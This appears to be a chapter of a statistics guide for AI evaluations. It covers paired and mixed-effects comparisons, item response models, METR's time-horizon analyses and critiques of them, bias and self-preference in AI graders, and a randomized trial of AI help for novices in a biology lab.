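When two AI models attempt the same tasks, the choice of tasks affects the gap between their scores much less than it affects either score. A hard task lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels out in the difference.

### Pairing results by task

In the running example, B scored 60% and A scored 50%. These are their success rates on each task:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Average |
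|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model A | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| AI model B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| B minus A | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 points |

An analyst who treats the two rows as separate tests adds their variances:

unpaired SE = √(0.236/6 + 0.208/6) = 0.27

A *paired* comparison starts from the six differences in the bottom row, which have a variance of only 0.012:

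paired SE = √(0.012/6) = 0.045

The general rule that connects the two is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

Here the covariance is 0.216, so the variance of the difference is 0.236 + 0.208 − 0.432 = 0.012. The two AI models' success rates have a correlation of 0.97 across tasks, so almost all of the variation cancels.

With the t-distribution's multipliers, the unpaired 95% interval for B's advantage runs from −51 to 71 points, and the paired one runs from −1.5 to 21.5. Six tasks are too few to conclude that B is almost certainly better, even though the paired interval suggests it. B's lead consists of three extra successes, one on each of three tasks. If A and B were equally good, three tasks with unequal results would all favor the same AI model 25% of the time.

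The paired standard error of 0.045 is also too small. Random variation between runs gives the difference a standard error of 0.071 even if the six tasks are the only ones of interest. The standard error for new tasks should be at least that large, since it must also account for the choice of tasks. The paired estimate came out smaller because the three extra successes happened to be spread evenly across tasks. If all three had been on task 4, the scores would still be 50% and 60%, but the paired standard error would be 0.10.

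Mixed-effects models pair the results automatically. In the simplest one, the gap between A and B on task j is

logit(p_Bj) − logit(p_Aj) = (a_B + t_j) − (a_A + t_j) = a_B − a_A

The task effect t_j cancels whatever its size, assuming B's advantage in logits is the same on every task. If that advantage varies, an accurate error bar must also account for the pair effect u_ij.

### More than two AI models

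With K AI models there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs to compare, and each comparison can produce a false positive. Six models make 15 pairs. If 15 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

Making several comparisons between AI models raises the chance of a false positive, but by less when the models share tasks, because the comparisons are not independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good AI models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six comparisons was significant in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% if the comparisons had been independent.

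The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It reduced the false-positive rate to 4%. The *Holm* correction applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others, so it finds more real differences with the same protection against false positives. Another option is to begin with an *omnibus test* of whether the AI models differ at all, which had a false-positive rate of 5%.

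If a mixed-effects model treats the AI models as fixed effects, comparisons between them still need a correction for multiple comparisons, because their estimated abilities do not shrink. Treating the abilities as draws from a common distribution would shrink the estimates towards each other, but how much protection this gives depends on the estimated spread of that distribution.

### Six AI models on MMLU-Pro

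Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open AI models, with about seven billion parameters each, on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%, close enough for the method to affect the ranking.

| Method | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, from the separate standard errors | about 0.016 |
| Paired by question | 0.0128 |
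| Mixed-effects model with subject effects only | 0.0157 |
| Mixed-effects model with subject and question effects | 0.0130 |

The correct mixed-effects model gives nearly the same standard error as the paired comparison. The two methods are mathematically the same when there are two AI models, no missing results and an ordinary linear regression. The mixed-effects model is more convenient with many AI models or missing results, but it is not more precise here.

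Mandujano Reyes first tried the version with subject effects only. It allowed some subjects to be harder than others, but treated six answers to the same question as no more alike than six answers to different questions in that subject. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore stayed in the error term, and the standard error was almost as large as without pairing. The software fitted this version without problems, so the only sign of the mistake was that its results disagreed with those of a simple paired test.

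Pairing helped much less than in the running example. It cut the standard error by about a fifth, which implies a correlation of only about 0.4 between two AI models' answers. Each AI model answered every question once, and at scores this low many correct answers were probably guesses. Pairing does not remove the noise that guessing adds.

Five of the 15 differences were significant at the 5% level with or without pairing, and three remained significant after either correction. Two of those three were also significant in the mixed-effects model. The third, Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B, narrowly missed, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033, a gap too small to base a ranking on. Pairing had a larger effect on the omnibus test, lowering its p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005.

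The corrected statistical model still assumes that each subject has the same effect on all six AI models, so the subject effects cancel in every comparison. If one AI model is better at law and another at chemistry, the differences between their scores will be similar on questions within a subject. The standard error of 0.0130 does not account for this similarity, but Miller's clustered formula for paired differences would. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new subjects could instead add an effect for each pairing of AI model and subject.

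In another experiment, Mandujano Reyes found that the software sometimes estimated the variances between groups and between questions as zero, and then reported the results of an ordinary regression without random effects. Analysts should therefore check the estimated variances before trusting the standard errors.

### Item response models

Educational testers have long faced a similar problem, because students who take different versions of an exam still need comparable marks. Their solution is *item response theory*, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The simplest version is the *Rasch model*:

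logit(p_ij) = a_i − d_j

Here a_i is the ability of AI model i, and d_j is the difficulty of task j. If the difficulties are random effects, this is the simplest mixed-effects model again, with d_j = −t_j. A common extension gives each task its own slope s_j, called its *discrimination*:

logit(p_ij) = s_j × (a_i − d_j)

The higher a task's s_j, the more sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones, and when s_j is near zero, ability hardly affects the result.

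An item response model estimates each task's difficulty from the results of all the AI models that attempted it, which makes fair comparisons possible when some results are missing. Suppose a third AI model, C, attempts only tasks 4, 5 and 6, and passes 4 of 15 runs. Its score of 27% is much lower than A's 50%, but A passed only 1 of 15 runs on those three tasks and B passed 3, so C may well be the best of the three. Unlike the average scores, an item response model accounts for the difficulty of the tasks C attempted.

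The drawback is the assumption that a single ability scale fits all tasks. In the Rasch model, an AI model that is better at one task must be better at all of them. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, show how this assumption can fail. On four public AI research tasks, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, and Opus 4.6 had 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Both failed another public task every time. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimization problems, which all four tasks involve. A single ability estimate averages this strength with its performance on everything else.

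The same approach can combine whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses item response theory to put AI models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a switch to Bayesian fitting, which gives the index better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

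### METR's time horizon

Ability in logits has no obvious meaning, so METR translates it into human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time humans need for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the human works, and AI models are usually much faster.

METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For each AI model separately, it then fits a logistic curve:

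logit(p) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Setting p to 80% instead gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and β about 0.6, which gives an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. The same curve predicts a success rate of 98% on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks.

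The suite contains about 80 families of similar tasks, with between one and 20 tasks each. METR gives every task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four single tasks. To get an interval, it uses a *hierarchical bootstrap*:

1. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original suite.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
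3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Fit the curve to the result and record h.

The interval is the middle 95% of the values recorded over many repetitions. It accounts for the choice of tasks as well as random variation between runs, so it is meant for a quantity like generalized accuracy. The curve has no random effects, and the nesting affects the results only through the weights and the resampling.

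These intervals are wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives one of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which overlaps the interval for Opus 4.5, about 2.8 to 12.2 hours. But METR fits and resamples each AI model independently, although the models attempt the same tasks, so comparing their separate intervals exaggerates the uncertainty about which is better. METR's Thomas Kwa wrote in January 2026 that METR's error bars for comparisons would be a bit smaller because AI models' results are correlated. To account for this correlation, an analyst could draw one set of task families and tasks, fit both AI models' curves to it, and record the ratio of their time horizons.

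### METR's check of its own assumptions

In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its model fitting, METR published a note by the statistician Alexander Barry on how much its results depend on modelling choices. The fitting software had been subtracting a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to giving β a normal prior centered on zero. METR had therefore unintentionally used a prior belief that task length makes little difference. Removing the penalty lowered recent AI models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

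Barry then considered partial pooling, which would shrink each AI model's slope towards the average slope. This is more sensible than shrinking it towards zero. To test it, he repeatedly left out one task family, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the missing results. The predictions kept improving as the shrinkage got stronger, so the best version was complete pooling, with the same slope for every AI model. The individual slopes were so noisy that estimating them separately made the predictions worse.

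Opus 4.6 then had the longest time horizon, so it was the most sensitive to such choices. The table shows its 50% time horizon under several alternatives.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve | 12 hours |
| Same slope for all AI models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
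| Private tasks only, and corrected | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The third row is strange because better performance gives a lower 50% time horizon. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. Fitting the curve to them therefore flattens all of it, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% time horizon falls while the 80% time horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

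The result for private tasks mostly reflects the AI research tasks where Opus 4.6 improved so much. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considered the high scores legitimate. Even so, a few tasks changed the estimate by 40%.

Human times are also noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, just as the highest score among many groups is usually partly luck. To correct for this, Barry added noise to the times and measured how much the time horizon changed. Doubling the noise variance multiplied the horizon by about 1.57 on average, so removing the noise should divide it by about the same factor, which would reduce a 12-hour horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. This extrapolation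 is very uncertain, because the added noise had no effect in some simulations and more than doubled the horizon in others.

All of these estimates are inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the lowest is barely inside it. METR concludes that the choice of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty. However, the alternatives all lower the estimate for Opus 4.6, so 12 hours was probably too high, even though the interval is wide enough to include them.

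### Random effects for tasks and families

METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted all the results together, using 228 tasks in 79 families and 26 AI models. In the notation used above, their full statistical model is

logit(p_ij) = a_i − βd_j

d_j = f(log₂ T_j) + u_family(j) + e_j

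The difficulty d_j of task j has three parts: an expected difficulty f(T_j) based on the human time T_j, a random effect u shared by all tasks in a family, and a random effect e_j for the task itself. Both random effects are normally distributed, with spreads that can change with task length. The function f is a *spline*, a smooth curve built from several pieces, and it must not fall as tasks get longer.

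The statistical model also has a beta-binomial layer for the correlation between an AI model's runs of the same task. Assuming independent runs, METR's curve with a common slope predicts that about 60% of pairs of AI model and task would have the same outcome in every run, but 83% did. Nguyen and Fithian attribute the difference to correlation between runs, and use the beta layer to account for it. However, the curve also leaves out task effects, and differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length can produce unanimous results too. The comparison therefore shows that the model without either addition is wrong, but not how much of the difference is due to correlated runs and how much to task effects.

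Difficulty for AI models, given by f, rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. An increase in the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and METR's plot shows them as equal steps.

*BRIDGE* (2026) fitted an item response model with task-specific slopes to several benchmarks and found that difficulty was linear in the logarithm of human time, with no such exception. The flat stretch may therefore be specific to METR's tasks in that range.

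Nguyen and Fithian tested their estimates by leaving out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results on them. They used four scores, each with three different weightings of the task families, for twelve measures in total. One score counts as an error each case where an AI model fails a task shorter than its 50% time horizon or passes a longer one. Their new statistical model did better than METR's curve with a common slope on all twelve measures, and that curve did better than METR's original method on eleven.

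The twelve measures use the same data, so they are not independent confirmations. The gain came mostly from AI models of the GPT-4 era with time horizons of two to 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters. Some of these models' new time horizons were outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves were almost the same. For most individual AI models, the difference in predictive accuracy was too uncertain to tell which method was better.

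It is also doubtful that the random effects were responsible. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a simpler version with the same kind of flexible curve but no task effects, family effects or beta layer, and it too beat METR's curve on all twelve measures. All twelve depend only on the predicted average success rate for tasks of a given length, so they don't measure how well a statistical model describes the correlation between runs. The test therefore supports the curved relationship between human time and difficulty, but provides little evidence about whether the hierarchical parts give better error bars.

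After rescaling, the abilities a_i from the full version match the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than the new time horizons do. METR's straight-line method therefore seems to measure general ability on the suite very well, even where it converts that ability into the wrong number of minutes. For ranking AI models, it is almost as good as the full version.

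### Four trends that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian item response model to METR's time-horizon results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Moss modeled task difficulty as linear in the logarithm of the time humans take, with a random effect for each task. Ability followed a trend over release dates, with a random effect for each AI model because AI models released on the same day can differ in ability.

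Moss tried four shapes for the trend. In the linear version, ability rises at a constant rate, so the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic version accelerates, the power-law version can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating version levels off. All four fitted the past about equally well. They had the same average squared error, 0.067, and their leave-one-out scores differed by at most about six points. But they gave very different dates for future 50% time horizons:

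| Trend | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

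Each interval is valid only if its trend is right, so none of them covers the uncertainty about which trend to use. Moss concludes that the forecast depends heavily on the analyst's prior beliefs about the trend's shape. The estimated doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1) applies only to the linear version.

The leave-one-out comparison was unlikely to distinguish between the trends because, as in the GAIA example, leaving out single results mostly tests predictions for AI models and tasks that have other results in the data. Those predictions hardly depend on the trend. A harder test would leave out all results from the newest AI models and predict their abilities from the older ones, but even this would have little power with so few AI models.

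METR researchers replied that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that over the whole period the linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. When Moss added the older AI models, the trends' scores differed by even less, about three points. A single smooth trend of any shape fit poorly around a bend in the data before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer AI models do little to distinguish the trends because their time horizons are so uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, which is about 16 months of progress at Moss's doubling time.

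### Which 80% time horizon?

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% time horizon can mean two things. The *typical* version is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% success rate on tasks of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* version is the length at which its success rate across all tasks of that length averages 80%. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on a one-hour task of average difficulty, but half of all one-hour tasks are two logits easier and half are two logits harder. Its success rates on the two halves are 97% and 35%, which average to 66%, because the harder tasks lower the average more than the easier ones raise it. At 50% the two effects cancel, so the two versions are the same.

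The marginal version is the useful one for predicting success on a new task. Moss's marginal estimates were much lower than METR's, which the original post attributed to METR computing the typical version. METR's staff disagreed, because METR's curve has no separate term for difficulty. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length therefore flatten the curve, which brings it closer to the marginal version. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong. For what METR's staff took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% time horizon was about 110 minutes in Moss's typical version, 42 minutes in METR's analysis and 5 minutes in Moss's marginal version.

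Barry agreed that the marginal version is correct, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human completion times were guessed rather than measured. Moss's statistical model treats errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty, whereas Barry defined the time horizon using only tasks with measured times.

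Differences in difficulty also cannot explain the whole gap between Moss's two versions. In that analysis, one standard deviation of unexplained difficulty has the same effect as making a task 4.7 times longer. If difficulty alone decided every result, an AI model would pass 80% of tasks that are 0.84 standard deviations below its ability. Those tasks would be 4.7^0.84, or 3.7, times shorter than the ones it passes half the time, but Moss's two versions differ by a factor of more than 20. The rest of the gap probably comes from the tasks' slopes, which also vary in Moss's statistical model. Tasks with nearly flat curves keep the average success rate down even when they are very short.

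Two Bayesian analyses of much the same data gave different estimates, one about an eighth as long as METR's and the other twice as long. Nobody has yet shown which is closer to the truth.

### Errors in the human times

Most of these analyses treat human times as exact, although METR had to rely on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, which made the intervals for time horizons 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failed attempt usually means the task takes longer than the successful times suggest. This correction goes in the opposite direction to Barry's.

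The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version because shared errors cancel, as they do in a paired comparison. If all human times are too short by the same factor, every AI model's time horizon is too short by that factor, and the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. An error that grows with task length does not cancel. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

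A better statistical model also cannot make up for missing tasks. The suite has none longer than 30 hours, and METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship between human time and difficulty could become flat or steep again beyond the range of the data.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update to METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one judgment task, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, AI models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI models continue to improve faster at coding than at judgment, one ability scale will fit the combined results badly, and evaluators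 will need at least two scales.

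## When graders and human participants add further levels

Graders and human participants both add levels to the data. Tasks that require judgment usually need a grader, so the score depends on the grader as well as on the AI model. Grading by hand is slow, so evaluators often use another AI model, called an *autograder* or AI judge. In other studies the score depends on a human participant, for example when researchers test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work.

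### A regression that includes the grader

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, put the grader into the same regression as the AI model. One analysis then estimates both how good the AI model is and how biased the grader is. For scores from 1 to 10, the equations are

logit(P(score ≤ j)) = c_j − φ

φ = β₀ + β₁G + β₂M

G is +1 for an autograder and −1 for a human grader, so the autograder is more generous than the human by 2β₁. M is +1 for AI model A and −1 for model B, so A is better than B by 2β₂. Both differences are in logits on φ, a hidden quality scale that the *cutpoints* c_j divide into scores.

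The model uses cutpoints because one point may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. In one of the paper's examples, a score of 6 covers 1.82 logits and a score of 9 only 0.62, so crossing the range for a 6 takes about three times as much improvement as crossing the range for a 9. The cutpoint between 6 and 7 is 3.11, so an answer with φ = 3.11 has a 50% chance of scoring at least 7. If the grader is one logit stricter, the chance falls to 27%.

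*Many-facet Rasch models*, which education researchers use for exam graders, follow the same idea. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends one for AI leaderboards, in which the score depends on

ability − task difficulty − grader severity − threshold

Including grader severity in the regression matters most when different graders mark different AI models. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a human grader gives every answer 7 while an autograder gives it 5. If the human marks 40 of A's 50 answers and 10 of B's 50, and the autograder marks the rest, A averages 6.6 and B averages 5.4. The regression compares answers marked by the same grader, so this false gap disappears. If both graders mark every answer, the plain averages are already fair, and the regression is mainly useful for estimating the grader's bias.

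### What the examples found

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated data:

| Question | Simulated data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the autograder stricter? | 100 answers, each marked by one human and one autograder | Yes, and the 95% interval excludes zero |
| Which AI model is better? | The same design, with 50 questions answered by A and B | A is better, and the autograder is again stricter |
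| Do autograders favour their own AI model? | A second autograder added | Probably, but some intervals overlap |
| Do humans and autograders differ as groups? | Three graders of each kind | Humans are more generous |
| Do graders disagree about particular questions? | Four questions, with 25 answers from each AI model | No clear sign of it |
| Do graders prefer longer answers? | Choices between pairs of answers from three AI models | Yes, especially the autograder |

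These results show what the method can report but provide no evidence about real graders. Dubois and colleagues also don't check how often the intervals contain the simulated effects.

The comparison of humans and autograders is the hierarchical one. Each grader's effect is a draw from a distribution for its type:

β_grader ~ Normal(μ_type, σ²_type)

Dubois and colleagues' hierarchical model lets an evaluator generalize to other graders of the same type, but with only three graders of each type, the result depends heavily on the prior for σ. The model also predicted the data no better than a simpler one, which they attribute to having simulated the data without a hierarchical structure.

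In the example with four questions, they also calculated *Krippendorff's α*, a measure of agreement between graders that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was below zero, but rose substantially after they removed each grader's average strictness and simulated the scores again. Most of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences in strictness, which an evaluator can correct, rather than random noise.

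Several graders mark the same answer, but the equations leave out a level that real data would have, the quality of each particular answer. This omission probably makes the interval for the difference between graders wider than necessary, as with the question effects that Mandujano Reyes first left out. It would also make simulated graders agree too little, because they could agree only about which questions are hard and which AI model is better. Adding a random effect for each answer would fix both problems.

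### Detecting a grader that favours itself

Self-preference is an *interaction*, an effect specific to one pairing of grader and AI model. The next table gives invented average scores in logits. Autograder A is model A, and autograder B is model B.

| | A's answers | B's answers | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Autograder A | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Autograder B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

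Two simple checks both mislead here. Autograder A gives its own answers 1.5 logits more than B's, but 1.0 of that is a real difference in quality, according to the human. It also gives its own answers a lower score than the human does, which looks like modesty but only reflects its general strictness. The right measure is a difference between differences:

(1.5 − 0.0) − (2.0 − 1.0) = 0.5

Autograder A therefore favours itself by 0.5 logits, and so does autograder B.

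Without the human row, an analyst would know only that the two autograders' gaps differ by 1.0. A might be 1.5 logits better, with only autograder B biased, or 0.5 logits better, with only autograder A biased. More answers or runs cannot settle which is true, because both explanations predict the same scores. Comparing two autograders also cannot reveal a bias they share, such as scoring confident prose too highly. The scores alone cannot determine average severity either, because making every answer one logit better and every grader one logit stricter changes no predicted score.

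Even with human grades, the choice of coefficients matters. Dubois and colleagues give each grader and each AI model an overall effect, and each pairing an additional effect. Adding 0.3 to a grader's overall effect and subtracting 0.3 from all its pairing effects leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the priors separate the overall effect from the pairing effects. They look for self-preference by comparing the intervals for individual pairing effects, and some of those intervals overlap. Calculating the difference in differences in each posterior draw would be better, because the data do determine that quantity.

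### Length and quality

For choices between two answers, Dubois and colleagues use

logit(P(first answer wins)) = β₀ + pair + grader + b_grader × length difference

The slope b is a random effect, so the effect of answer length can differ between graders. If b is 0.5 logits per 100 extra tokens, an answer 200 tokens longer than an equally good rival wins 73% of the time instead of 50%.

But longer answers may be better, for example because they explain more. The equation accounts for the average difference between two AI models, not for the quality of each answer, so a positive slope alone doesn't prove bias. A difference between the autograder's slope and the human's is better evidence, if the human's taste is the standard.

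*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave longer answers higher scores, but that this association nearly disappeared after accounting for human scores. Length bias also depends on the judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) used mixed-effects models on real preferences and found that one AI judge, Skywork, lacked the length bias of the other three.

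### How biased real graders are

Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected answers from nine AI models to 596 prompts, 5,364 in all. Three trained people scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the nine AI models scored all the answers too. The regression for judge j is

judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j × human score + γ_j × own answer + λ × same family + η

Here δ_j is the judge's general severity, and η adjusts for the quality being scored. The self-preference γ_j is how much higher the judge scores its own answers than other answers with the same human score, and λ is the equivalent for other models from the same developer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers by about 0.02 on a scale where most averages were between 0.90 and 1. That is small, but about as large as the difference between the two models' scores. Llama 3 8B scored its own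 answers lower than others with the same human score.

Errors in the human scores could produce some of this effect. If half the variation in the human scores is noise, the regression corrects for only half of any real difference in quality. An unbiased judge whose answers really were 0.04 better would then appear to favour itself by 0.02. Noise on that scale is plausible, because the average Krippendorff's α between the human raters was only 0.28. However, the results were similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with those of AI judges from other families. Their standard errors allow for unequal noise but not for the grouping of many scores under each answer, so their intervals may be too narrow.

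In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference when judges did not know who had produced the work. After they controlled for quality and severity, a small effect in the opposite direction remained. But judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recommends comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a similarly wrong answer from another AI model, because a judge that misses mistakes on hard questions may look biased towards itself when it is only unreliable.

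Severity is better established, and it can be much larger. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI judges each marked 977 Portuguese student essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 below. All 12 still had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant shift doesn't change a correlation.

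| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, including its prompt | 14,552 | 60% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 17% |
| Judge × prompt | 245 | 1% |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14% |
| Repeated marking by the same judge | 1,877 | 8% |

One judge marking an essay once has a typical error of √(4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877), or 98 points, relative to the average of all such judges. Repeating the marking reduces only the last component, so the error is still 88 points with unlimited repeats. Averaging five judges who each mark once reduces it to 44. Adding judges doesn't remove a bias that they share, and these 12 were on average almost 90 points stricter than the humans.

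Calibrating against a small sample of human-graded essays removes most of the shift in an AI judge's scores. The typical difference between the judge's score and the human score fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-graded essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The remaining difference comes largely from disagreement about individual essays and errors in the human scores, which subtracting a constant cannot correct. Evaluators also have to repeat the calibration when the judge changes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, so an evaluator who upgraded the judge between two tests could mistake the change for a large fall in ability.

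### A trial with 153 participants

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks, 77 people could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, while 76 could use only the internet. Both groups had the same five tasks. The researchers preregistered the main outcome, completing all three "core" tasks (tasks 2 to 4).

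Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The table shows *risk ratios*, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The one-sided p-values come from tests of whether AI increased success.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.76 |
| Task 1 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.33 |
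| Task 2 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.06 |
| Task 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.75 |
| Task 4 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.19 |
| Task 5 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.29 |

No result was significant, but the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. If AI made no difference and the tasks were independent, the AI group would still lead on at least four tasks 19% of the time, and one group or the other would do so 38% of the time.

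The trial was too small for its main question. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but the actual success rates were lower. At those rates, they calculate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Participants as a random effect

Hong and colleagues then fitted four Bayesian models to the results of all five tasks. The most complete one has the form

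logit(p_ij) = a_j + b_j x_i + s_i

s_i ~ Normal(0, σ_s²)

Here x_i is 1 if person i had access to AI, a_j is how easy task j is without AI, b_j is the effect of AI on that task, and s_i is the person's skill. The hierarchical version partially pools a_j and b_j across tasks, while the independent version estimates them separately for each task. The other two models are the same versions without the skill term.

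Both groups attempted the same tasks, so task difficulty largely cancels when the groups are compared. But each person belonged to only one group, so differences in skill do not cancel, and leaving out the skill term s_i would usually make the interval for the effect of AI too narrow.

Leave-one-out cross-validation strongly favoured including skill:

| Statistical model | Leave-one-out score (higher is better) |
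|---|---|
| Skill effects, partial pooling across tasks | −309.0 |
| Skill effects, independent tasks | −310.8 |
| No skill effects, partial pooling across tasks | −362.7 |
| No skill effects, independent tasks | −364.9 |

Skill effects improved the score by about 54 points, while partial pooling improved it by only about 2. "Skill" here includes anything that makes a person's results similar across tasks, such as leaving early and missing several tasks at once, or being unable to attempt task 4 before succeeding at task 2. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, skill effects still improved the score by 36 points.

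The cross-validation is therefore good evidence for participant effects. It is only weak evidence about whether AI had similar effects on different tasks, because it leaves out one result at a time and there are only five tasks.

### The pre-specified test and the pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues chose the version with the best score. It gave a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. For a "typical" new task of this kind, the risk ratio was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of 86%.

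The pre-specified estimate of 0.79, which suggests harm, is compatible with the pooled estimate of 1.32, which suggests benefit. The pre-specified estimate depends on nine people who completed all three core tasks, and one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups almost equal. The pooled estimate also uses partial successes and results from the other tasks, where the AI group usually did better. Its interval is about half as wide on a logarithmic scale, a gain that would normally require about four times as many participants.

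When AI gives a small benefit on every task, pooling can detect it where separate tests might miss it. Suppose AI raises the log odds of success by 0.4 on each of five tasks, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.35. A one-sided test of a single task would detect the benefit 31% of the time. A test of the average would detect it 82% of the time if the five estimates were independent, or 53% if they had a correlation of 0.3 because the same people attempted every task. Pooling still helps, but an analysis that ignored this correlation would overstate the gain.

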